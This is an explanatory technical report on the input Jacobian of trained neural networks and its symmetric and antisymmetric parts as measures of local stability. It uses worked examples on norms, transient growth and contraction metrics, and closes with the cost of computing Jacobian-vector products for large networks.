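# The Jacobian and its symmetric part as measures of local stability in trained neural networks

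## What does a network's Jacobian measure?

The Jacobian of a neural network is the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, evaluated at a particular input. It describes how the output would change if that input changed very slightly. People compute it to find out whether a small disturbance, such as sensor noise, a rounding error, or a few altered pixels, will grow or shrink inside a network. For some networks, the matrix splits into a symmetric part, which determines how fast a disturbance grows or shrinks at first, and an antisymmetric part, which only rotates it.

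Once training has fixed a network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, the network can be treated as a function f that turns one list of numbers x into another list f(x). For example, it might turn pixel brightnesses into a score for each class. The function is a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed curve, the activation function, to each entry of the result. Common choices are tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

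### The linear approximation

With one input and one output, the derivative f′(x) is the slope of the tangent line, and following the tangent instead of the curve gives

f(x + δ) = f(x) + f′(x)δ + remainder.

In their lecture notes *Matrix Calculus (for Machine Learning and Beyond)*, Bright, Edelman and Johnson (2025) define the derivative by requiring that the remainder, the error in the tangent approximation, shrink faster than the input change δ as δ goes to zero. A remainder of δ² qualifies, but so does δ to the power 1.001, which shrinks only slightly faster than δ. The definition therefore doesn't specify how small δ must be for the tangent to be a useful approximation.

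Now let x and f(x) have two entries each. Change only the first input, by δ₁, and the first output changes by about (∂f₁/∂x₁)δ₁, where ∂f₁/∂x₁ is the ordinary derivative with the other input held still. Then change the second input by δ₂, which adds about (∂f₁/∂x₂)δ₂. (Strictly, that second derivative belongs to the point already shifted by δ₁, but if the derivatives vary continuously the difference disappears into the remainder.) The second output works the same way. The four derivatives form a table with one row per output and one column per input. That table is J, and the two sums are the matrix product Jδ:

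f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ.

For a network f with n inputs and m outputs, the Jacobian J at an input x is a matrix with m rows and n columns. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the formal condition that the length of f(x + δ) − f(x) − Jδ, divided by the length of δ, goes to zero as δ does. If f is linear, with f(x) = Ax, then J equals A at every x and f(x + δ) − f(x) − Jδ is exactly zero.

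### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units with tanh activation, and two outputs. Its first weight matrix W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its second, W₂, has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). Written out, the network is

f₁(x) = 2 tanh(x₁ + x₂) + tanh(x₁ − x₂)

f₂(x) = tanh(x₁ − x₂).

For any network with one hidden layer, *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives each entry of J as a sum over the hidden units: the weight from input j into the unit, times the slope of the activation function there, times the weight from the unit to output i. At x = (0.5, 0.5) the hidden units receive 1 and 0. The slope of tanh is about 0.42 at 1 and exactly 1 at 0, so ∂f₁/∂x₁ is 2 × 0.42 + 1 = 1.84. The other entries follow in the same way, and J has rows (1.84, −0.16) and (1, −1). Pushing the first input upwards by three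 different amounts gives:

| Step δ | Predicted change Jδ | True change | Length of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | (0.184, 0.100) | (0.177, 0.100) | 0.0065 |
| (1, 0) | (1.84, 1.00) | (1.17, 0.76) | 0.71 |
| (10, 0) | (18.4, 10.0) | (1.48, 1.00) | 19.2 |

For the small step, the prediction is off by about 3%. For a step ten times as long, the error is about 110 times as large and roughly half the size of the true change. By the last row, the prediction is useless. Since tanh never exceeds 1, f₁ can never exceed 3, but Jδ keeps growing with δ.

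### How large is a Jacobian?

The length of Jδ depends on the direction of δ, so "the size of J" needs a definition. As δ ranges over all steps of length 1, the vectors Jδ trace out an ellipse (an ellipsoid in more dimensions). The lengths of its half-axes are the singular values of J, which one can find by hand by taking the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ. In the example they are 2.20 and 0.76. To first order, a short step along (0.95, −0.32) becomes 2.20 times as long, and a perpendicular one shrinks to 0.76 times its length.

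The largest singular value is the spectral norm, which measures the worst case over all input directions. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) uses it to measure how sensitive a network's output is to its input. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values; here it is 2.33. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) explains why it describes the average case. Adding independent random noise of variance ε to every input coordinate produces an expected squared output change of ε times the squared Frobenius norm, because the cross terms between coordinates average out. Both norms are called Jacobian sensitivity, but they can differ by a factor of up to the square root of the number of nonzero singular values, so it matters which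 one a paper reports.

Neither norm measures how the stretching is spread over directions. In *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, Chung and Kim (2026) studied 26 pretrained image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a vector for other programs to use). For each encoder, they divided the square of the sum of the leading singular values by the sum of their squares. This ratio is roughly the number of directions to which the encoder responds about equally; for the small network above, it is 1.6 out of a possible 2. Across the encoders, it correlated at 0.69 with accuracy on a test of matching pictures by which shape is in which position. The correlation is strong but has some glaring exceptions. MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches of images, had a ratio of 27.9, close to the 28.8 of Barlow Twins, the best encoder on the test. But MAE got only 18%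 of the matches right, below the 25% expected from guessing, while Barlow Twins got 45%. Chung and Kim caution against treating the ratio as a universal measure of quality.

### What "local" means

J depends on the input at which it is computed. In the example, at the origin, J has rows (3, 1) and (1, −1). At (10.5, 0.5), where the longest step in the table ends, both tanh curves are nearly flat and every entry of J is practically zero. From J at that point alone, one would conclude that the network hardly reacts to its input, yet a step of length 10 back along the same path changes the output by 1.78. J at one point therefore can't bound the change in output over a distance without a limit on how fast J changes. Suppose that, along the path, the spectral norm of the difference between J at two points is at most M times the distance between them. Then the error of the linear prediction is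 at most M‖δ‖²/2, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the step. In the example, M = 3.6 is large enough, which guarantees an error below 0.018 for the first step in the table and below 1.8 for the second. The true errors were 0.0065 and 0.71.

ReLU networks generally have no such M. Novak and colleagues describe how a ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear, up to a constant, inside each one. J is constant within a region and jumps at the border, so the linear prediction is exact up to the border but has no guaranteed accuracy beyond it, even though the second derivative is zero wherever it exists. They also measured the Frobenius norm of J in a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Along an ellipse through three training images, the norm fell markedly near each image, while it stayed roughly constant along random ellipses far from any real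 digit. The norm at a training image is therefore a poor guide to its value between training images.

Averaging J over many inputs does not solve the problem. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the matrices being averaged. For example, a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right both preserve the length of every vector, but their average is the zero matrix. They found the same kind of mismatch in four open language models, where the singular values of the average Jacobian from a middle layer to the final layer differed from those of the individual Jacobians.

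### Inputs or weights, one layer or all of them

"The Jacobian" can also mean the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, with the input held fixed. In the example, this is a 2 × 8 matrix because the network has eight weights. *Derivatives and Inverse of Cascaded Linear+Nonlinear Neural Models* (2017) distinguishes the two. The input Jacobian is relevant to decoding a stimulus and to how different two stimuli look, while the weight Jacobian concerns the model's parameters. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) combines both in one matrix, with a column for every input and every parameter.

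The weight Jacobian and the input Jacobian are different matrices, but they are related. The first layer's weights and the input enter the network only through the product W₁x, so changes to either affect the rest of the network through that product. For a network with a single output, let g be the derivative of the output with respect to W₁x. The derivative with respect to W₁ is then gxᵀ, and the derivative with respect to x is W₁ᵀg, so the norm of the input gradient is at most the norm of the weight gradient times the spectral norm of W₁, divided by the length of x. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) uses this link to prove that, at a solution that fits the training data, the average squared input gradient is at most a constant times a "flatness" measure, which is small when moving the weights changes little. The measure must first exclude weight changes that leave f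 exactly the same, and the implication holds in only one direction, from flatness to smoothness. From here on, J is the input Jacobian.

A network's Jacobian also differs from a layer's because, for a chain of layers, it is the product of the layers' Jacobians, by the chain rule. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) writes the derivative of hidden layer ℓ with respect to the input as J_ℓ ⋯ J₂J₁, where each factor is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes times a weight matrix. The order of the factors matters because matrices do not generally commute. The norms of the factors also don't determine the norm of the product. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer's Jacobian has a spectral norm of 2, but their product is the identity, which has a norm of 1. Multiplying the two layers' norms gives a loose upper bound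 of 4.

### Which Jacobians are square?

Every matrix has singular values, but only a square one has a symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2. The symmetric part makes sense only if output i and input i are the same quantity in the same coordinate, because it averages entry (i, j) with entry (j, i). The 2 × 2 matrix in the worked example is square but doesn't meet this condition. If its outputs are scores for "cat" and "dog", listing the dog score first leaves both singular values unchanged but lowers the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part from 1.90 to 1.14.

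Image denoisers have square Jacobians because they take in a noisy image and return a cleaner one with the same number of pixels. Recurrent networks do too, because they turn a state into the next state. Transformers, the design behind current language models, pass a vector called the residual stream from block to block, and each block adds its output to it. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) treats depth as a kind of time and writes a block's Jacobian as J = I + R, where the identity matrix I represents the vector passed along and R represents the block's own contribution.

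An equilibrium network outputs a vector z that another application of the network's update would leave unchanged, and a solver finds z by iteration. The map from the input x to z usually has a rectangular Jacobian, but the network also defines an operator on z itself, whose Jacobian is square. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (Li, Leong and Chaffey, 2026) writes this operator as F(z) = (I − W)z − (Ux + b), with weights W, U and b, so its Jacobian with respect to z is I − W.

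An ordinary classifier's Jacobian has no symmetric part because it isn't square. For example, a network that sorts 28 × 28 pixel digits into ten classes has a 10 × 784 Jacobian. A classifier's Jacobian also depends on whether one differentiates the raw scores or the probabilities computed from them. Novak and colleagues chose the probabilities after finding that the Jacobian of the raw scores predicted test performance less well.

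### Two meanings of "margin"

Researchers use "the margin" for two different quantities. The classification margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. If a solver is looking for a zero of an operator, the monotonicity margin, m, is a positive lower bound on the eigenvalues of the operator's symmetric part. For the F above, m is the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of I − W. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021) is about the classification margin, and Li and colleagues mean the monotonicity margin.

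The first is a length in input space that varies from image to image, and J gives a linearised estimate of it. The second depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every image. A single network can have both, and confusing them can then lead to serious errors. For example, the equilibrium network that Li and colleagues trained on handwritten digits has m = 0.227, but we can't work out from m alone how far a given 4 is from being read as a 9.

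## What do the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of the Jacobian show?

Suppose that J is square and that its inputs and outputs share coordinates, as in a recurrent network. Then J is the sum of a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A:

S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2.

Transposing S leaves it unchanged, and transposing A flips its sign. For example, if J has rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), then S has rows (−1, 5) and (5, −1), and A has rows (0, 5) and (−5, 0).

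For any vector v, vᵀAv is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, vᵀAᵀv, which is −vᵀAv. Only zero equals its own negative, so vᵀAv = 0 and therefore

vᵀJv = vᵀSv.

If v has length 1, vᵀJv is the component of Jv along v. S alone therefore determines whether J pushes v outwards or inwards, and A contributes only a push at right angles to v.

The squared Frobenius norms of S and A also add up to that of J. Expanding the squared norm of S + A gives the two squared norms plus twice the sum of all the products SᵢⱼAᵢⱼ. The (i, j) and (j, i) terms of this sum cancel because S has the same value in both places and A has opposite values. In the example, 52 + 50 = 102. We can therefore measure how much of J is antisymmetric by A's share of the squared norm, here 49%.

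*Differential equations as models of deep neural networks* (2019) describes how each part of a network's weight matrix acts on the vector of activations. The symmetric part only stretches or shrinks the vector along a set of perpendicular axes, while the antisymmetric part rotates it around the origin. In a convolutional network, which slides a small list of weights (a kernel) across an image, an antisymmetric matrix corresponds to a kernel that changes sign when reversed, such as (−1, 0, 1), which responds to slopes. The kernel (1, −2, 1), which responds to peaks and dips, is symmetric.

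### Growth rates in continuous time

Let a state x move according to dx/dt = f(x), and let δ be a very small difference between two trajectories. To first order, dδ/dt = Jδ. Half the squared length of δ then changes at the rate

d/dt (½‖δ‖²) = δᵀJδ = δᵀSδ.

Because S is symmetric, δᵀSδ is at most μ‖δ‖², where μ is the largest eigenvalue of S. This μ is the logarithmic norm of J. Dividing by ‖δ‖ shows that the length itself grows at a rate of at most μ‖δ‖, and so, if J is constant,

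‖δ(t)‖ ≤ e^(μt) ‖δ(0)‖.

If J changes along the trajectory, the integral of μ over time replaces μt.

Germund Dahlquist and Sergei Lozinskii introduced the logarithmic norm in 1958 to bound the errors of numerical solutions to differential equations. Higham (2022), in *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?*, defines it as the limit of (‖I + εJ‖ − 1)/ε as ε shrinks to zero from above. To see why this limit is the largest eigenvalue of S, note that the squared spectral norm of I + εJ is the largest eigenvalue of

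(I + εJ)ᵀ(I + εJ) = I + 2εS + ε²JᵀJ.

For small ε, the last term is negligible, so the norm is about 1 + εμ.

Despite its name, the logarithmic norm μ isn't a norm, because it can be negative. This makes it useful, since the bound e^(μt) decays when μ is negative, whereas e^(‖J‖t) can never decrease with time. For a pure rotation, where J has rows (0, −5) and (5, 0), the spectral norm is 5, so its bound would allow a perturbation to grow 148-fold in one unit of time. The logarithmic norm is 0, which correctly rules out any growth. Higham also proves that μ is the smallest number θ for which e^(θt) bounds the growth at all times, so improving the bound requires a constant in front of the exponential.

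Ecologists call the same number reactivity, and numerical analysts call it the numerical abscissa, as Fruchart and Vitelli (2026) note in *Nonreciprocal many-body physics*, a review of systems in which A affects B differently from how B affects A.

### Eigenvalues and transient growth

The usual test of stability for a linear system uses the eigenvalues of J instead of those of S. If every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part, all perturbations eventually die out. In 1902 Ivar Bendixson proved that the real part of every eigenvalue of J lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of S.

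Let Jz = λz, where z has length 1 and may have complex entries. Then λ = z\*Jz = z\*Sz + z\*Az, where z\* is the conjugate transpose of z. The first term is real and lies between the extreme eigenvalues of S, so the real part of λ does too. The second term is purely imaginary and its magnitude is at most the spectral norm of A, so the imaginary part of λ has the same bound.

*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) lists a looser bound that can be computed without the eigenvalues of S. The real part of each eigenvalue of J is at most the number of rows times the largest absolute value among the entries of S. For the J above, this bound is 10, while Bendixson's inequality gives 4.

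So if all the eigenvalues of S are negative, those of J must have negative real parts. The converse is false. For example, both eigenvalues of J = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] are −1, but the eigenvalues of S are 4 and −6. A perturbation along (1, 1) grows at first at a rate of 4, even though every perturbation eventually decays. After time t, a perturbation (a, b) has become e^(−t)(a + 10bt, b). For a perturbation along (1, 1), the second coordinate adds to the first faster than the first decays, until the second has become too small to do so.

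| Time t | Decay suggested by the eigenvalues, e^(−t) | Largest actual stretch | Bound from the logarithmic norm, e^(4t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 3.15 | 7.39 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 3.72 | 54.6 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 163,000 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.34 | 485,000,000 |

At t = 0.1 the logarithmic norm is almost exactly right, while the eigenvalues are misleading. By t = 5 the logarithmic norm is useless, but the eigenvalues at least predict decay correctly.

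Transient growth of this kind requires J to be non-normal, meaning that JJᵀ and JᵀJ differ. Writing J as S + A and multiplying out gives

JJᵀ − JᵀJ = 2(AS − SA),

so J is normal exactly when S and A commute. For a normal J, the logarithmic norm equals the largest real part of the eigenvalues, and there is no gap between the two tests. In a non-normal system, A can rotate a perturbation out of a direction in which S shrinks it and into one in which S stretches it. Start the example along (1, −1), where the initial rate is −6. By t = 0.1 the perturbation has shrunk to 0.64 of its original length. But by t = 0.2 it points along (−1, −1), the direction of fastest growth, and at t = 1 it is 2.4 times as long as at the start. A can't lengthen anything by itself, but it affects what S does next.

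Non-normality alone doesn't guarantee initial growth. If we replace the 10 in the example with a positive number b, the matrix is always non-normal, but the largest eigenvalue of S is −1 + b/2, which is positive only when b exceeds 2. *Non-normality, reactivity, and intrinsic stochasticity in neural dynamics* (2018) makes the same distinction for models of neural activity: among stable systems, those with initial growth are all non-normal, but not vice versa. (Fernando and Guitchounts found that the block computations in the language models they measured were non-normal at every layer.)

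The logarithmic norm also does not determine how large the transient gets. Doubling every entry of J doubles the initial growth rate to 8, but the peak is still 3.72 because the system passes through the same states, only twice as fast. *Non-normality, optimality and synchronization* (2022) gives another pair of 2 × 2 systems with equal peaks and different initial slopes.

Fruchart and Vitelli bound the peak with the Kreiss constant, the largest value of Re(z)‖(zI − J)⁻¹‖ over all complex numbers z with a positive real part. The peak is at least this constant and at most e times the number of dimensions times the constant. In the example the constant is 2.60, so the peak is between 2.60 and 14.1. That range is useful in two dimensions, but in a state with 4,096 coordinates the upper limit is about 11,000 times the lower one.

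Non-normality also amplifies continuing noise. If independent white noise of unit strength continually disturbs each coordinate, the state of a normal system with two eigenvalues of −1 settles to an average squared length of 1. Fruchart and Vitelli give this as the minimum for any system with those eigenvalues, and only a normal matrix attains it. Solving the equations for the non-normal example gives 26, so an estimate based only on the eigenvalues would understate the typical size of the fluctuations by a factor of about five.

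### The answer depends on the coordinates

Suppose the second coordinate is recorded in units a tenth as large, so that its value is ten times as big. The system is the same, but its Jacobian now has rows (−1, 1) and (0, −1). The eigenvalues of J are still −1, while those of S become −0.5 and −1.5, so all perturbations, measured in the new units, shrink from the start. The antisymmetric share of J also falls from 49% to 17%.

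The two results are consistent because the calculations measure different lengths. In the original units, the new squared length is δ₁² + 100δ₂², which gives the second coordinate enough weight that its decrease outweighs the increase in the first. A change of units can also turn shrinkage into growth. The symmetric matrix with rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2) has eigenvalues −1 and −3, so all perturbations shrink. After the same rescaling, its rows are (−2, 0.1) and (10, −2), and the largest eigenvalue of S is about 3, so some perturbations initially grow. Rotating the axes changes neither lengths nor the eigenvalues of S.

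Length has an obvious measure for images because all the pixels share the same scale, but the hidden units of a network often have no natural scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's outputs. A positive eigenvalue of S for a hidden state may therefore reflect only an arbitrary choice of scale.

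Contraction theory deals with this by looking for a norm, or way of measuring length, in which perturbations shrink, instead of relying on the given coordinates. The tutorial *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, by Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, requires only that such a norm exist, together with a positive rate c at which trajectories approach each other.

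In practice, one often chooses a matrix Θ and measures Θδ instead of δ. This gives the squared length δᵀMδ with M = ΘᵀΘ, and M is called the metric. If Θ varies along the trajectory, differentiating Θδ gives the generalised Jacobian that Jouffroy and Fossen (2010) use in *A Tutorial on Incremental Stability Analysis using Contraction Theory*:

(dΘ/dt + ΘJ)Θ⁻¹.

One then applies the test to the symmetric part of this matrix. The rescaling above is the simplest case, in which Θ is constant and multiplies the second coordinate by 10.

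A good metric also gives a better bound in the original coordinates. The new length is always between one and ten times the old one. Since the new length decays at least as fast as e^(−0.5t), the old one is at most 10e^(−0.5t) times its initial value. At t = 5 this bound is 0.82, compared with a true maximum of 0.34 and the bound of 485 million in the table. The factor of 10 allows for transient growth. Multiplying the second coordinate by a larger number k brings the guaranteed rate, 1 − 5/k, closer to 1, but also increases the factor of 10 to k.

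For a linear system with a constant J, if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, there is a metric in which every perturbation shrinks, even while its ordinary length is growing. One such metric measures a perturbation by the integral of its squared length from the current time onward. This integral shrinks because it covers less of the perturbation's trajectory as time passes.

In a nonlinear network, J varies with the state, which makes a suitable metric much harder to find. Suppose J is the matrix [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] in one region and its transpose in another. Both matrices have only the eigenvalue −1, and each has a metric in which perturbations shrink, but no constant metric works for both. Such a metric M would have to make all eigenvalues of MJ + JᵀM negative for both matrices, and therefore for their average. Their average is S, and no M can meet this condition for S because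 S has a positive eigenvalue, 4. A system that switched rapidly between the two matrices would grow at a rate close to 4.

A metric that varies with the state can sometimes succeed where a constant one fails. Lohmiller and Slotine (2023) explain in *Contraction 2.0 Natural Metrics in Contraction Analysis* that the standard method is to solve a matrix inequality for the metric. Failing to find a metric doesn't show that the network is unstable. This report later covers the conditions under which a metric proves stability.

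### Networks that act in steps

A residual network doesn't change its state continuously. Each block adds something to the state all at once. If G is the Jacobian of what the block adds, a perturbation v becomes v + Gv, and

‖v + Gv‖² = ‖v‖² + 2vᵀSv + ‖Gv‖²,

where S is now the symmetric part of G. The last term is the ε² term that disappeared in the definition of the logarithmic norm. In a network, the steps have a fixed size, so it doesn't disappear. It is never negative, and the antisymmetric part contributes to it.

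The matrix G with rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0) is antisymmetric, so its symmetric part S is zero. In continuous time, it rotates a perturbation v by half a radian per unit of time and preserves its length. But each discrete step adds Gv, which is half as long as v and at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, each step multiplies the length by √1.25, or about 1.118, so after 32 steps the perturbation is 35.5 times as long.

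The stretching comes from the size of the steps. Replacing each step with ten steps a tenth as large leaves the total rotation about the same, but the length grows by a factor of only 1.49. With a hundred steps a hundredth as large, the factor is 1.04. If g is the spectral norm of G, the extra term is at most g²‖v‖², so a step shrinks every perturbation if the largest eigenvalue of S is below −g²/2. For blocks with a large g, the logarithmic norm can be the wrong measure, and the spectral norm of I + G gives the exact worst-case stretch of one step.

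Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, treat a residual network as a sequence of such steps, each approximating the motion of a continuous system by the forward Euler method. With step size h, they require |1 + hλ| ≤ 1 for every eigenvalue λ of the layer's Jacobian. Any nonzero imaginary eigenvalue λ = iω violates this condition, because |1 + ihω| = √(1 + h²ω²) is greater than 1. When they build layers from antisymmetric weight matrices, they therefore subtract a small multiple of the identity. For the rotation of size 0.5, subtracting 0.134 times the identity from G is just enough to cancel the stretching. *Information propagation dynamics in Deep Graph Networks* (2024) does the same for networks that pass information along the edges of a graph.

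A strongly negative S isn't always desirable, because contraction can erase the differences between inputs that a classifier needs. Haber and Ruthotto illustrate this with three ten-layer networks whose states have two coordinates. In the first, both eigenvalues of the weight matrix are 2, and nearby inputs move rapidly apart. In the second, both eigenvalues are −2, and all inputs collapse towards the origin. This network is stable but loses the differences between inputs. In the third, the weights generate a rotation, and the network roughly preserves distances. With their step size of 0.1, lengths near the origin grow by about 5% over the ten layers.

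Antisymmetric weights don't guarantee an antisymmetric Jacobian, however, because each row of the weight matrix is multiplied by the slope of the activation function at that unit, and the slopes can differ. For example, if the weight matrix is a rotation with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) and the slopes are 1 and 0.42, the Jacobian has rows (0, −1) and (0.42, 0). Its eigenvalues are still purely imaginary, but its symmetric part S has eigenvalues of ±0.29, so some perturbations grow at first even in continuous time.

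The slopes can also give the Jacobian eigenvalues with positive real parts when the weight matrix has none. Haber and Ruthotto infer that this can't happen because the slopes are never negative, but the matrix with rows (1, −2) and (2, −1.5) is a counterexample. Its eigenvalues have a real part of −0.25, and multiplying its second row by 0.42 raises this to +0.19. A safer condition is that all the eigenvalues of the weight matrix's symmetric part are negative. A lemma in *Homogenization of Dissipative, Noisy, Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2016) implies that, under this condition, multiplying the rows by any positive slopes leaves the real parts of the Jacobian's eigenvalues negative. The lemma doesn't apply to the counterexample, whose symmetric part has an eigenvalue of 1.

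Transient growth occurs in discrete steps too. The University of Oxford's *Pseudospectra Introduction* notes that if all of a matrix's eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size, its powers eventually go to zero but may grow first. Repeating the step x → x + Gx with G = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] gives an extreme case. Each step multiplies x by I + G, which has rows (0, 10) and (0, 0), and both of its eigenvalues are 0. The first step turns (0, 1) into (10, 0), and the second turns (10, 0) into zero.

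### A symmetric Jacobian means there is a potential

If A is zero at every input, then J is symmetric everywhere, and f is the gradient of some scalar function V, provided that the set of inputs has no holes. Conversely, if fᵢ = ∂V/∂xᵢ for a smooth V, then entry (i, j) of J is the second derivative of V with respect to xᵢ and xⱼ. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so J is symmetric.

To go from a symmetric J to V, one can construct V directly by adding up f along the straight line from the origin to x:

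V(x) = ∫₀¹ x·f(tx) dt.

Differentiating with respect to xᵢ gives the integral of fᵢ(tx) plus t times the sum over j of xⱼ ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ. Because the Jacobian is symmetric, we can replace ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ with ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ. The integrand is then the derivative of t·fᵢ(tx) with respect to t, so the integral is fᵢ(x). This works if the set of inputs contains the line segment from the origin to each of its points.

The condition about holes matters. Fruchart and Vitelli give the example of an angle that increases at a constant speed. Its Jacobian is a single zero, which is symmetric. But no V exists for it, because V would have to keep changing in the same direction all the way around the circle and still return to its starting value.

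If a state moves according to dx/dt = −∇V(x), then V falls at the rate ‖∇V‖² until the motion stops. Such a system can't cycle, since it would have to return to a higher value of V. The best-known neural example is the Hopfield network, a 1982 model of memory whose connections are equally strong in both directions. This symmetry ensures that the network settles into a stored pattern. Later researchers made the connections asymmetric so that a network could run through a sequence of patterns instead. But a symmetric Jacobian doesn't by itself imply stability, because V may have no minimum and S may have eigenvalues of either sign.

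Whether a system is a gradient system also depends on the coordinates. Rescaling turned the symmetric matrix with rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2) into an asymmetric one, and it does the same to any gradient system whose coordinates interact. In the new coordinates the motion has the form −Γ∇V, where Γ is a matrix with positive eigenvalues. V still falls, so the system still can't cycle, even though its Jacobian would fail a symmetry test in those coordinates.

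Splitting the weights is different from splitting the Jacobian. In *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026) trained recurrent networks of 64 to 1,024 units to reproduce three noisy systems, including an oscillator. They divided each weight matrix W into a symmetric part, whose dynamics descend an energy E, and an asymmetric part, which produces the rotation. Because the activation slopes differ between units, the symmetric part's dynamics have the form −K∇E, where K depends on the state, rather than that of an ordinary gradient.

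They couldn't use the plain formula (W + Wᵀ)/2 either. Their weights confine the activity to a subspace with only a few dimensions, but Wᵀ doesn't, so the symmetric half would push the state out of it. They instead used the closest symmetric matrix that keeps the state inside. The remainder was asymmetric but generally not antisymmetric. For one of the three systems, the chaotic Dadras system, the symmetric part alone led to a single resting point. For the oscillator, it pushed the state towards the centreline of the cycle and then off to infinity. Neither part alone behaved like the whole network, whose behaviour depends on both acting together.

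### Rectangular Jacobians

For the rectangular Jacobian of a classifier with 784 inputs and ten outputs, one uses JᵀJ instead of S. This 784 × 784 matrix is always symmetric. For a perturbation v,

vᵀJᵀJv = ‖Jv‖²,

so JᵀJ gives the squared length of the output change. At most ten of its eigenvalues, the squared singular values of J, can be nonzero. To first order, at least 774 perpendicular input directions therefore have no effect on the scores.

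JᵀJ can't replace S, because it compares the length of an input change with that of the output change, while S gives the rate at which a state moves towards or away from a neighbouring state. *Euclidean Contractivity of Neural Networks with Symmetric Weights* (2023) gives both formulas, with JᵀJ for the spectral norm and J + Jᵀ for the logarithmic norm. Doubling J doubles S but quadruples JᵀJ. More importantly, JᵀJ has no negative eigenvalues, so it can't distinguish movement inwards from movement outwards. For example, I, −I and a quarter-turn rotation all have JᵀJ = I. As Jacobians of continuous systems, the first makes every perturbation grow, the second makes every perturbation shrink, and the third only rotates them.

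When J is square, one can compute both, and the relation between them is

JᵀJ = S² − A² + SA − AS.

The term −A² equals AᵀA, so rotation adds to Jacobian sensitivity as much as stretching does. In the example with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), the spectral norm is 10.1, while the logarithmic norm is 4 in the original units and −0.5 after rescaling. A large spectral norm therefore doesn't imply that a continuous system is unstable. For a classifier, which produces its scores once without feeding them back in, one can instead compare the singular values with the distance to a change of class.

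## How are these quantities computed for large networks, and at what cost?

The Jacobian J of a large network may not fit in memory, but software can compute the products of J and Jᵀ with vectors without building J. These products are enough to estimate the norms of J and the eigenvalues of its symmetric part S.

### Multiplying by J without building it

By the chain rule, J = J_L ⋯ J₂J₁, with one factor per layer. Multiplying a vector v by J₁, the result by J₂, and so on up to the last layer gives the Jacobian-vector product (JVP) Jv. Multiplying a vector u, which has one entry per output, by the transposed factors from the last layer back to the first gives the vector-Jacobian product (VJP) Jᵀu. Automatic differentiation libraries such as PyTorch provide both, and backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in training, is a VJP.

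In the worked example from the first section, the slopes of the two hidden units at (0.5, 0.5) were 0.42 and 1. For v = (1, 0), multiplying by W₁ gives (1, 1), multiplying by the slopes gives (0.42, 1), and multiplying by W₂ gives (1.84, 1), which is the first column of J. For u = (1, 0), multiplying by W₂ᵀ gives (2, 1), multiplying by the slopes gives (0.84, 1), and multiplying by W₁ᵀ gives (1.84, −0.16), which is the first row of J.

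A layer with n inputs and n outputs takes n² multiplications in a forward pass, an ordinary evaluation of the network. A JVP or a VJP takes another n², so each product requires about as much computation as one more forward pass. The exception is attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens (words or pieces of words). It multiplies pairs of matrices that both depend on the input, so by the product rule the derivative has two terms, and these steps take about twice as many multiplications as in the forward pass. A VJP also needs more memory than a JVP because it goes through the layers in reverse order, so the software has to keep the intermediate values of the whole forward pass.

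### How big is the full matrix?

A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, so the Jacobian of a denoiser for such images has 196,608², or 38.7 billion, entries. These take up about 155 GB as 32-bit numbers. Building the Jacobian takes one JVP per column, or about five and a half hours for a single image if each JVP takes a tenth of a second.

Small Jacobians can be computed in full rather than estimated. The 10 × 784 Jacobian of a digit classifier takes ten vector-Jacobian products, one per row, and fills 31 kB.

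A transformer layer with a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide is an intermediate case, and its Jacobian for a single token takes up 67 MB. Fernando and Guitchounts computed these Jacobians exactly for 32 layers and 1,000 text samples, which amounts to 131 million products, each through one layer. Storing all the matrices would take about 2 TB, but keeping a running mean requires only one matrix per layer.

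They reduced the computation by giving each layer only the last token of each text. With only one token to attend to, the attention weight is always 1. The Jacobian therefore leaves out how the attention weights respond to a perturbation, which is part of the layer's sensitivity when it processes real text.

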